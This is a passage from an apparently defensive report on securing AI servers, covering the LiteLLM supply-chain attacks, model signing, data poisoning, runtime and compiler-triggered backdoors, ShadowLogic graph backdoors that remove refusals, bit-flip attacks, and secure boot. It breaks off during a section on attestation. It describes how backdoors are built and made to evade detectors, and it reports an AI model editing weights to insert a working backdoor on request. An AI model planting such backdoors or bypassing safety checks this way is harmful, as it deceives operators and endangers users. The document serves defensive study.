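- On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the system and steal a GitHub token. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and gave access to all its code.
- The attacker then used this access to steal tokens from two more engineers.
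- On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the approval step that should have made this harder, allowing any two engineers to release a new version. According to IT-Administrator, the team wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The attacker had stolen enough engineers' credentials to act as both engineers, and used a third account to delete records of the release.

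The attacker also changed the pipeline to take its source code from the repository Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The pipeline built the malicious code and signed it with LiteLLM's own credentials.

Anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. It correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had approved the file and that nobody had changed it since. The developers hadn't intended to release that code, but nobody can tell that from a signature when an attacker controls the signing system. Trusted Publishers has the same limitation. PyPI gave a credential to the approved workflow, as designed, but the attacker had changed what the workflow did.

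This time the malware was also in the official Docker images, including the one labelled "latest". The image that had protected customers in March therefore delivered the malware in October, unless they had also pinned it to a specific version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and the Docker images stayed available for about two and a half hours. The package had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited by The Vanguard USA.

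The October malware also stole credentials and ran whenever Python started. About four and a half hours after the first theft, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. As in March, there are no reports that the malware changed any model's answers.

### Would a build record have exposed the attack?

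Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was built. The build service records the source code and workflow it used, then signs that record together with the file's hash. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add records that follow SLSA, a common standard for build provenance.

The attackers in March uploaded their packages directly, so the packages had no record from LiteLLM's usual workflow. An installer that required such a record would have rejected them. PyPI says projects using Trusted Publishers can now provide these records, which help users notice when a release came from somewhere else. But the records only protect users whose software checks for them.

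Help Net Security reports that in the October attack, the Docker image's build record named the repository with the extra hyphen as its source. Software that required the exact name would have rejected the image, but a person skimming the record could easily have missed the hyphen.

Even an exact check would fail against a more careful attacker. The token stolen from the owner gave access to the real repository, so the attacker could have put the malware there, and the build record would then have shown the right source. This would have been riskier for the attacker, because anyone reading the public code could have noticed the change.

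A stronger check is to have an independent group build the same version from the public source code and compare the result with the published file. In October, the official source code for version 1.107.0 contained no malware, so a file built from it would have differed from the published one. But this check works only if the same code always produces exactly the same file. In many projects it doesn't, for example because the build tools insert the current time.

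The table shows how each defence would have worked against the three attacks if users had set it up in advance and their installer had enforced it.

| Defence | torchtriton, 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked version and hash | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Three-day cooldown | Delays it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Publisher's signature | Blocks it | Blocks it if the attacker can't reach the signing key | Doesn't block it |
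| Build record naming the exact source | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks the Docker image |

The easiest way to stop the October attack would have been for LiteLLM to cancel the exposed key in May. Giving the experimental system a token with fewer permissions would also have limited the damage.

### Signing models and training data

Developers can sign models much as they sign software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. A large model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. If someone later changes, adds or removes a file, the signature check fails.

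The developer can sign with a private key or use Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account and records it in a public log. Developers who watch the log can discover a stolen account by spotting signatures they didn't make, although possibly only after users have downloaded the model.

Model signing would stop an intruder who changed the weights on a download site but couldn't sign them. It would also expose a copy that someone else uploaded under a similar name, if users checked who signed it. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had the kind of control that LiteLLM's attacker had in October, because that attacker could make the developer's own system sign altered weights. A signature also doesn't make a pickle file safe to open, because the signing tool signs whatever files the developer gives it.

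Attackers can also tamper with the data before training starts. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends recording where data come from, using hashes to detect changes during storage and transfer, and signing approved revisions. These measures wouldn't have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM, which targeted software.

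Some large collections of training images have a different weakness. They are just lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections for $60.

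If the collection's creators record a hash of every original image, developers can detect these replacements. But websites also resize and compress images, which changes their hashes, so a strict check would throw away many harmless images along with the malicious ones.

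## What can hostile or faulty code do inside the running program?

Lock files and signatures control what an operator loads. Once the program is running, hostile code on the machine can overwrite the weights in memory while the files on disk still pass every check. A compiler fault, extra operations in the model's file or one flipped bit in an instruction can also make a model malfunction even when all its weights are correct.

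### Overwriting weights in memory

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a running model. The attack assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model and already controls the victim's machine, through root access on Linux or an administrator account on Windows. A malicious library inside the model's own process would have similar access.

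To prepare the change in advance, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and labels those examples with the answer they want. They use gradients to find the weights that would most help the model learn that answer, then continue training the model, changing only those weights. On the victim's machine, the attacker's program finds the weights in memory and overwrites them with the new values. Security software may flag a download of hundreds of megabytes, so a small change is less likely to be noticed.

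Costales and colleagues tried this on four models. The table shows the results of changing up to 1,000 neighbouring weights in every layer.

| Model | Total weights | Accuracy on normal inputs | Triggered inputs that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malicious PDF files | 107,400 | 96.54% → 96.53% | 54.07% → 97.03% |
| Handwritten digits | 3.3 million | 99.24% → 99.15% | 8.93% → 99.97% |
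| Photographs in ten categories | 45.9 million | 95.01% → 93.68% | 9.89% → 98.53% |
| Steering angle for a car | 2.1 million | 98.05% → 99.98% | 33.16% → 100.00% |

The steering model turned right whenever a small pattern appeared in the corner of the camera image. Its accuracy on normal images rose because the original model had not been fully trained, so any further training improved it.

Much smaller changes also worked. In the photograph classifier, changing 1,000 weights (0.002% of the model) produced the attacker's answer for 92.8% of triggered images, although normal accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Those weights take up 4 kilobytes, compared with 184 megabytes for the whole model.

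The attack changes only the copy in memory, so the weight file still passes its hash and signature checks. Checking the weights in memory would reveal the change, unless the attacker used root access to switch that check off.

The malware searched main memory. On a GPU server, the attacker would have to change the copy in GPU memory instead, probably by running code inside the model's process.

### Could an attacker patch a language model this way?

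Recent work suggests that preparing such a change no longer requires much expertise. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five AI models the weights of smaller models and asked them, in ordinary language, to add a backdoor. The AI models could read and edit the weights but had no training examples and couldn't run the smaller models or calculate their gradients.

One target was a version of Qwen2.5 with about half a billion weights, trained to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was supposed to make it label any article ending in the word "flag" as sports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and the backdoor then worked on all 1,710 articles with the trigger word. Accuracy on normal articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%. The other four AI models failed on this target, with success rates of at most 3.45%.

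As with the image backdoors, the edited model only had to choose a label, not write a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues also lacked complete records of the attempts, so they couldn't estimate how often such a request would succeed. They mention another method, Microsoft Research's Lazarus, that comes closer to a serious attack. It changes a small number of dormant neurons so that an AI agent acts maliciously when it meets a trigger.

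The edits to Qwen took place before deployment. An attacker with root access could in principle write the same values into a running server's memory, since they take up less than half a megabyte, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The compiler fault that affected Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved XLA, the compiler that translates Claude's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips.

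To choose each token, Claude's software takes the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 99%, and picks one of them at random. It therefore has to find the highest probabilities first.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Claude calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32, a more precise format that the chip handles faster. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, while another has rounded the same token's probability to 0.4004. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010, it drops the most likely token.

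Anthropic added a workaround, then replaced it in late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) with code meant to fix the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. This method should only make mistakes among the least likely candidates, but the compiled version returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model settings.

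For example, if Claude gave "Paris" a probability of 95% as the capital of France, the software could drop "Paris" and choose from the remaining 5%. The weights and probabilities would be correct, but the user would get a wrong answer.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September, after about ten days. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, the day its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), first listed that model as affected. Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests this bug affected. Its figure of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour is for the bug that sent requests to the wrong servers.

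Anthropic tests Claude before and during each release, but these tests missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong word. The same prompt could also work once and fail the next time, because the fault depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The other two bugs made users' reports contradictory, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

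Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most likely tokens. It also developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

### A backdoor that appears after compilation

An attacker can exploit the small changes that compilers make to a model's arithmetic. Compilers speed up models by combining and reordering operations. The new order is mathematically equivalent, but rounding can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

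In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that compilation normally changed a model's outputs by less than one millionth, which didn't affect any of the labels they checked. They then built models in which this difference switched on a backdoor. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model, and the victim tests it and compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler.

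The attack relies on activation functions, which in many models pass a number on only if it is above a threshold. The attacker designs a trigger that produces unusually high numbers just before the first activation function. If a triggered input produces 5.000000 in the original model and 5.000001 in the compiled one, the attacker sets the threshold between the two. Only a triggered input in the compiled model then produces a number above the threshold. The attacker trains the later layers to give a chosen label when they receive this number and the correct label otherwise.

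Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. They also tried the attack on two language models that classify text. The table shows four examples. The image examples used PyTorch's compiler on a GPU.

| Model and task | Normal accuracy before and after compilation | Triggered inputs that got the attacker's label, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 image categories | 87.65%, 87.65% | 10.80%, 100.00% |
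| VGG19, 100 image categories | 72.70%, 72.71% | 1.02%, 99.98% |
| ResNet34, 200 image categories | 65.51%, 65.50% | 0.71%, 99.90% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 66%, 66% | 19%, 99% |

The trigger worked no better than chance before compilation, but afterwards it worked at least 96.6% of the time in every combination of image classifier, compiler and hardware. The abstract gives this figure as 100%. The original and compiled classifiers gave the same label to at least 99.9% of normal images. Four backdoor detectors scored the uncompiled models about the same as clean models.

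The attacker can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. One backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only at chance level with the same compiler on a CPU or with either of the other compilers. A safety tester whose compiler or hardware differed from the victim's would therefore find nothing wrong.

Hashes and signatures don't detect this attack, because the weights are exactly what the publisher released and the compiler is genuine. The operator has to test the compiled model on the hardware that will run it, but ordinary test inputs won't contain the trigger, and compiled models usually can't calculate the gradients that some detectors need. So far, the attack has worked only on fairly small classifiers, not on chatbots.

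Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. They searched for inputs where a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could decide between them. In 31 of the models, they found inputs for which compilation changed the answer. This shows that compilation can change answers by accident, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in those models.

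### Extra operations in the model's file

Some model files contain both the weights and a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform. Someone who can edit the file can add a backdoor to the graph without retraining the model.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to two language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, in a common format called ONNX. These operations check the prompt for a secret phrase. If they find it, they shift the model's intermediate results away from the pattern linked to refusals. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

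Before the change, neither model answered any of the harmful test requests. With the secret phrase, Phi-3 answered 62% and Llama 70%, although the abstract gives a single figure of 60%. Responses took 1.2% longer, and answers to ordinary prompts looked the same as before.

The original weights don't change, so a check that hashes only the weights misses the backdoor. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, including the order of operations, and propose a public list of hashes for trusted models. This would detect changes to the file after the developer signed it. It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the signing system, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. Legitimate tools also rearrange graphs to make them run faster, so the operator would need a new reference hash after each conversion.

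### One flipped bit in the program's instructions

Rowhammer can damage a program's instructions as well as its weights. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attacks of this kind on models running on a CPU. FrameFlip (2024) targeted OpenBLAS, a library of numerical routines that many models use, so the attack doesn't depend on a particular model. A 2025 attack flipped bits in the instructions that compilers such as TVM generate for each model. Both attacks corrupted the arithmetic, so they could only ruin the model's answers.

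JITterFlip instead targets the code that directs the GPU. Many servers use just-in-time compilation, which compiles a model while the program is running and saves the result for reuse. At each step, code on the CPU checks for a suitable compiled version and then sends the work to the GPU. This code makes its choices with conditional jumps, instructions that send the program one way if a condition is true and another if it is false. On common processors, a conditional jump and its opposite can differ by a single bit. Flipping that bit reverses the choice but leaves a valid instruction, so the program may keep running.

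The effect depends on which choice the flip reverses. If the CPU no longer sends the right work to the GPU, the model produces gibberish. If the CPU stops reusing the compiled version, the model produces the same answer much more slowly.

The relevant parts of PyTorch contain 36,861 conditional jumps. The researchers ranked them by how likely a bit flip in each was to make the model produce gibberish or slow it down, then tested the top 20 for each effect. Five produced gibberish and ten slowed the model down. None of the jumps in three random samples of 20 had either effect. The researchers then caused the bit flips physically, using Rowhammer on the computer's main memory while the models ran on a GPU.

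| Model | Perplexity before and after a flip that causes gibberish | Response time before and after a flip that causes delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.78, 2,524 | 0.85 s, 105.9 s | 125 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.1, 120 million | 0.79 s, 76.5 s | 97 times |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.9, 411 million | 0.73 s, 77.9 s | 106 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04, 14,600 | 1.05 s, 107.3 s | 103 times |

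In the slow version, every token of the answer was the same as before the attack.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, so keeping the weights secret gives no protection. Five of the ten flips that caused delays worked on all four models. But the attacker must run a program on the same machine and know which version of PyTorch it uses, since the positions of the jumps can change between versions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues carried out the full attack on only one machine, which had DDR4 memory without error correction.

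### Why existing defences missed it

The team also tested two defences on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. FaR rearranges connections in a model so that flipped weights do less damage. LM-Fix, which runs a known test input, detected and repaired all four of the weight bits the team flipped. But neither defence helped against flips in the control code. One such flip raised perplexity by a factor of about 37,000, and another made the model 184 times slower.

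Neither defence could repair the problem, because the weights were already correct. LM-Fix compares the model's output with a stored copy, so it is unclear why its test input didn't reveal the gibberish. The test may not have run the damaged code, but the paper doesn't report whether it did. LM-Fix's failure to detect the slow version is easier to explain, because the output was still correct.

An operator would notice if a one-second answer took almost two minutes, but might blame heavy traffic or a network problem. The researchers suggest monitoring response times and looking for signs that the software keeps recompiling the model. Restarting the program may not fix the problem, because the operating system could load the damaged instructions again from its page cache.

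### Which protections would help?

Memory permissions control whether a program can read, write or execute each page of memory. A program's instructions are normally not writable, and an operator could make the weights read-only after loading them. Costales and colleagues say this should block their Linux attack, but the attacker could change the weights before they became read-only. An attacker running code inside the model's process could also make them writable again. Permissions don't stop Rowhammer, which needs no write access to the page it damages.

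Process isolation keeps ordinary programs out of each other's memory, but it doesn't stop someone with root access or a malicious library already inside the process. JITterFlip succeeds even when process isolation works correctly, so it is safer to keep other people's programs off the machine, as it is with attacks on GPU memory.

Code-integrity checks compare a program's instructions in memory with a trusted record. They could detect JITterFlip's change, but only after it happened. A check that only looks for jumps to forbidden places would miss it, because the reversed jump leads to a legitimate part of the program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also suggest duplicating important jumps so that one flip can't reverse the outcome. They warn that the checks depend on jumps that an attacker could also flip.

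| Cause | Memory permissions | Process isolation | Code-integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with root access overwrites weights | Can delay the attack | Doesn't help | Misses it unless it also covers the weights |
| Accidental compiler fault | Don't help | Doesn't help | Misses it |
| Backdoor that appears after compilation | Don't help | Doesn't help | Misses it |
| Extra operations in the model's file | Don't help | Doesn't help | Detects them if it covers the whole graph and has a clean reference |
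| Flipped bit in an instruction | Don't help | Doesn't help | Detects it at the next check |

Code-integrity checks miss both compiler problems because the instructions in memory are exactly the ones the compiler produced. To detect such problems, the operator has to run the same inputs with and without the compiler's changes and compare the results. This might have exposed the compiler fault that affected Anthropic if the tests had covered enough batch sizes, since the same code gave correct results on a CPU. It would be much less useful against the backdoor that Chen and colleagues built, because the two versions' results almost never differ unless the input contains the trigger.

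## What does secure boot guarantee?

Most defences inside a running server depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and what other programs may do. An attacker who replaces the kernel can turn off memory permissions, stop the integrity checks and change the model's weights. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by checking the signature of each piece of start-up software before it runs. A successful check means that an approved signer vouched for the software, but the software may still have flaws. The checks normally end before the server loads its Python libraries and weight files.

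### From power-on to the kernel

When an AI server starts, its processor first runs firmware from a chip on the motherboard. Many manufacturers permanently store a public key, or its hash, in the hardware, and a small built-in program uses it to check the firmware's signature. Intel calls its version of this check Boot Guard. Engineers call the stored key and built-in program a root of trust, because nothing else on the machine can check them.

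The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes the later stages in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025):

1. The firmware sets up the hardware and checks the start-up drivers it needs, such as those for storage.
2. It checks the boot loader, the program that finds and starts the operating system.
3. The boot loader checks the kernel.
4. Some kernels then check drivers and other modules before loading them.

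An attacker who changes one boot stage needs an approved signature or a flaw in an earlier stage to make the changed stage run. According to the NSA, machines set to start quickly may skip the checks on software that they use often or that hasn't changed.

### Which signatures count?

UEFI, the standard firmware on modern PCs and servers, uses lists of hashes and certificates to control what may run. A certificate is a file that links a public key to its owner. UEFI has four stores for these hashes and certificates.

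| Store | What it contains | Who can approve changes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed list (DB) | Certificates and hashes of trusted start-up software | Holders of a key exchange key or the platform key |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Certificates and hashes of software that must not run | The same |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | Keys that approve changes to the two lists | The holder of the platform key |
| Platform key (PK) | One key, usually the manufacturer's | The holder of the current platform key |

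The firmware checks the revoked list first. Software that matches an entry there doesn't run, even if its signature is valid. Software that matches neither the revoked list nor the allowed list doesn't run either. If the firmware blocks a driver that the machine doesn't need, the machine may still start.

Most AI servers run Linux, but motherboards don't usually come with a certificate from every Linux distributor. Microsoft therefore signs a small program called shim, which most firmware accepts. Shim contains the distributor's own key and uses it to check the next stage, so many Linux servers depend on a Microsoft certificate to start. Rented machines can work similarly, and AWS's *How UEFI Secure Boot works with Amazon EC2 instances* describes the same four stores.

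### The GPU and the management controller

A server also contains several smaller computers with their own firmware. The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) lists GPUs, network controllers, disks and management controllers among the devices whose firmware needs protection.

A GPU can have two kinds of firmware. One is a start-up driver from the card that the server's main processor runs, and UEFI can check this driver against its lists. The other runs inside the GPU, where UEFI doesn't check it, so the GPU needs its own root of trust. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have one built into the chip.

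A server can report that Secure Boot is on while its baseboard management controller is running an attacker's code. This controller is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) explains that it runs independently of the main processor, even when the server is shut down. It has its own operating system and needs its own checks.

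### How measured boot keeps a record

Secure boot doesn't prove to an outsider which software ran. Measured boot records every stage but doesn't block any of them, so many machines use both.

Before each stage runs, the stage before it computes its hash, called a measurement. It sends this to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, which updates a stored value:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

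H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The stored value starts at zero when the machine powers on.

A toy version of this uses two-digit numbers and replaces the hash function with simple arithmetic. It joins the old value and the measurement into a four-digit number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel are 12, 45 and 78. Someone then alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 46.

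| Stage | Original software | With the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Boot loader | 1245 → 81 | 1246 → 82 |
| Kernel | 8178 → 30 | 8278 → 33 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 30 to 33 because it depends on every earlier stage.

Software that runs later can't write 30 back directly. For the values that record start-up, the TPM accepts only new measurements, and these values return to zero only when the machine restarts and the measurements begin again. An attacker could try to find an extra measurement that restores the original value. In the toy version this is easy, because a measurement of 28 gives 3328, which leaves a remainder of 30. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

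A malicious boot loader could record a false hash for the kernel it starts, but the final value would still be wrong because the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own hash. The method relies on the first code that takes measurements to record them correctly.

The record is useful only if something compares it with the expected value, which also changes after legitimate updates. Disk encryption can make this comparison locally by having the TPM withhold the key if the value is wrong. The TPM can also sign the record so that someone elsewhere can check it. The NSA warns that some administrators wrongly assume Secure Boot is on because their machine uses disk encryption or a TPM.

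### What happens to two altered files?

Suppose an intruder with root access alters the boot loader and one Python library on a server's disk, and then restarts the server.

The firmware computes the boot loader's hash and finds that it no longer matches the signature. The hash isn't on the allowed list either, so the firmware refuses to run the file. If the server has no other approved boot loader, it won't start, and the operator will know that something is wrong.

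Suppose the operator restores the boot loader but doesn't notice the altered library. The firmware, boot loader and kernel all pass their checks. The kernel starts the program that serves the model, and Python loads the library and runs it. Secure boot reports no error, and the TPM's record of the start-up software is as expected.

The malicious LiteLLM packages would have passed for the same reason, as would a weight file with a backdoor. According to NIST's draft, a chain of trust ends once control passes to unverified code, and on an ordinary AI server this happens before the model loads.

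### Extending the checks to libraries and weights

Linux has two systems that can continue the checks after start-up. Both run in the kernel, so they rely on secure boot to make sure the kernel is genuine.

The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only section of a disk. It divides the section into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a tree of hashes like the one Sentry uses for weights. The operator signs the hash at the top of the tree or puts it in signed start-up software. Whenever the kernel reads a block from disk, it checks the block against the tree and returns an error if they don't match, so an altered Python library would fail to load.

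The second is Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which checks individual files. It can add their hashes to a record in the TPM, or refuse to open a file whose stored hash or signature doesn't match. The operator writes a policy that determines which files IMA checks, and a mistake in the policy can leave many files unchecked. For example, a policy that covers only programs and compiled libraries would miss most Python code, because Python opens its source files as ordinary data.

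| | dm-verity | IMA with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Updating one library | Build a new disk image, approve its top hash and switch the server to it | Sign the changed files |
| Loading a 140-gigabyte weight file | Checks each block as the kernel reads it | Usually hashes the whole file before the program can use it |
| Extra storage for that file | About 1.1 gigabytes of hashes | One signature |

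At the CPU speed that Gan and Ghodsi measured, hashing the whole 140-gigabyte file would take about seven minutes. That is a minor delay for a server that runs for weeks, but a major one for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises. An operator who uses dm-verity can keep weights and software in separate disk images, so that a small software update doesn't require rebuilding the image that holds the weights.

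A team that releases software every day will probably automate its signing, and an attacker who takes over the signing system can get malware signed too, as happened in the second of the two attacks on LiteLLM, in October 2026. Code that the server compiles at start-up has no signature, so the operator has to compile it in advance, let the server sign its own output or leave it unchecked.

Both systems check data as the kernel reads them from disk, so neither detects a bit that flips later in GPU memory.

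### Approved software with a flaw

Secure boot can fail even when every signature is genuine. BlackLotus, a bootkit (malware that runs before the operating system), exploited a flaw in the Windows boot loader. Microsoft had released a corrected version, but the old one still had a valid signature. An attacker who already had administrator access could install the old version, restart the machine and take control.

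The NSA says that affected machines still reported Secure Boot as on and enforcing its rules. But they had lost access to the allowed and revoked lists from the boot loader onwards. The bootkit then added its own Secure Boot values, so the machines accepted the attacker's software on later restarts.

The obvious solution was to add the vulnerable boot loaders to the revoked list, but there were so many versions that their hashes didn't fit in the memory many machines reserve for the list. Microsoft eventually dealt with the threat through patches and new checks in the boot loader.

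Linux had a similar problem called BootHole. A malformed configuration file could make a properly signed copy of GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, run an attacker's code. Several generations of GRUB had the flaw, and again some older machines didn't have enough memory to store the revocations for all of them.

### Keys that weren't secret

In a case known as PKfail, manufacturers shipped machines with test certificates they should have replaced before sale. The private keys for some of these certificates had become public.

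This is especially serious when the test certificate is the platform key. Anyone who has the matching private key can approve a new key exchange key, use that to add their own certificate to the allowed list, and sign a malicious boot loader. The firmware will accept the boot loader because every signature is valid.

Measured boot would help somewhat, because the TPM also records the contents of the four stores. Adding an attacker's certificate would change that record. But if the machine arrived with the test key, the operator might have saved the vulnerable set-up as the expected one. The NSA therefore recommends checking the certificates on machines when they arrive.

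### A signature on the wrong copy

The management controller's checks can fail as well. Nvidia's security researchers found a flaw in how the controllers in Supermicro servers verify new firmware. Supermicro patched the flaw in January 2025, but the patch didn't work. Ivanov (2025), of the firmware security company Binarly, explains why in *Broken Trust*.

A firmware file has several parts, and the controller used a table to select which parts to check against the signature. But the table came from the uploaded file, so an attacker could change it. The attacker could keep a copy of the genuine parts for the controller to check and put altered code where the controller would run it, and the signature check would still pass.

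An attacker needed administrator access to the controller to do this. Success gave them lasting control of it and potentially of the server's main operating system. The two flaws that Binarly found have medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact of one of them as "total" but recorded no exploitation as of 20 September 2025, according to GCVE (2025), a database of security flaws.

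One of the motherboards had a root-of-trust feature that should have caught altered firmware at the next start. But it checked only the controller's boot loader, so Ivanov's altered kernel ran anyway.

Supermicro patched both flaws, but Binarly bypassed the patches again. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that the January 2026 patches finally worked, after more than a year and three rounds of repairs. On the two boards Binarly examined, the new checks also blocked attempts to reinstall older, vulnerable firmware.

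Some weaknesses remained. Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, so the old firmware still had valid signatures and only the other checks blocked it. On one board, the new checks ran in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of the more protected area where checks had run before, so an attacker with root access to the controller might be able to bypass them.

### What happened when Microsoft's certificates expired?

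Microsoft issued its original Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and three of them expired in 2026. Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot security deadline arrives today* (2026) reported that the first expired on 24 June. The table lists the certificates' purposes and dates, with the dates taken from another Notebookcheck article.

| Certificate | Expiry in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Approves changes to the allowed and revoked lists |
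| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Signs other developers' start-up software, including shim |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | Signs the Windows boot loader |

Machines without the replacement certificates apparently kept starting. UEFI firmware generally doesn't reject a signature just because the certificate has expired. In February, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted that these machines would start normally and keep receiving ordinary Windows updates. On 31 October, after all three expiry dates had passed, Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) said that expired certificates don't stop Windows from starting. However, a website for Windows users is weak evidence about what happened in data centres.

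Microsoft says that a machine without the new Secure Boot certificates can't receive new revocations or fixes for its early start-up software. If researchers discover another flaw like the one behind BlackLotus, the machine will keep accepting the vulnerable boot loader.

Servers are more likely than home computers to miss the Secure Boot certificate update. Microsoft sent the certificates automatically to most personal machines, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) reports that organisations had to plan the update for servers. Some machines also needed new firmware from the manufacturer first. Windows Server doesn't show the new certificate warnings by default, according to Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026).

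Linux servers that start through shim can also be affected. A server with only the 2011 certificate will still accept its existing copy of shim but would refuse a later version signed only with the 2023 key, so a routine update could leave the server unable to start. A new graphics card could cause a similar problem if its start-up driver has only the newer signature. Turning off Secure Boot would avoid both problems, but Microsoft advises against this because it removes the protection against malicious boot loaders.

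### Restoring firmware after an attack

Refusing to run damaged firmware keeps a server safe but can also leave it unusable. SP 800-193 therefore covers recovery as well as protection and detection. NIST published the final version in May 2018. The 2017 draft sets these main requirements for devices that can recover:

- An attack that corrupts the active firmware must not, by itself, make recovery impossible.
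- The device, or another device that helps it, must be able to get an authentic copy of the firmware.
- A copy stored on the machine must be protected against unauthorised changes, and only a verified update or someone physically present may replace it.
- The device must check the signature of a copy from elsewhere before installing it.
- Important settings must have a backup, and the device must be able to return them to factory defaults.

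The draft also recommends logging each recovery and letting administrators start one themselves. It recommends blocking unauthorised returns to older versions with known flaws, because a server could otherwise restore the same vulnerable firmware that the attacker exploited. It also recommends keeping a copy of the damaged firmware where practical, because overwriting it may destroy evidence.

Under the draft standard, a server counts as "resilient" only if every device critical to starting and running it meets the requirements for protection, detection and recovery. On an AI server, these devices would normally include the management controller and the GPU. The standard doesn't cover the model's weights, so the operator needs a separate clean copy of them. After a serious attack, it makes sense to restore the firmware first, because a compromised management controller could tamper with a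 newly installed operating system and everything loaded after it.

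## Can a remote user verify which model is running?

People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the server, so they usually have to trust the company that runs it. That company might make mistakes or save money by running a cheaper version of the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that offered access to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions scored only 61 to 72% for similarity to a reference version in how they used software tools.

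A user can get better evidence in two ways. One is attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of what software it loaded. The other is for somebody with a trusted copy of the model to recompute some of the server's answers.

### How attestation works

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a model on a rented server. The server's processor holds a private key, and the chip maker has issued a certificate for the matching public key. Before the hospital sends any records, the two machines go through these steps:

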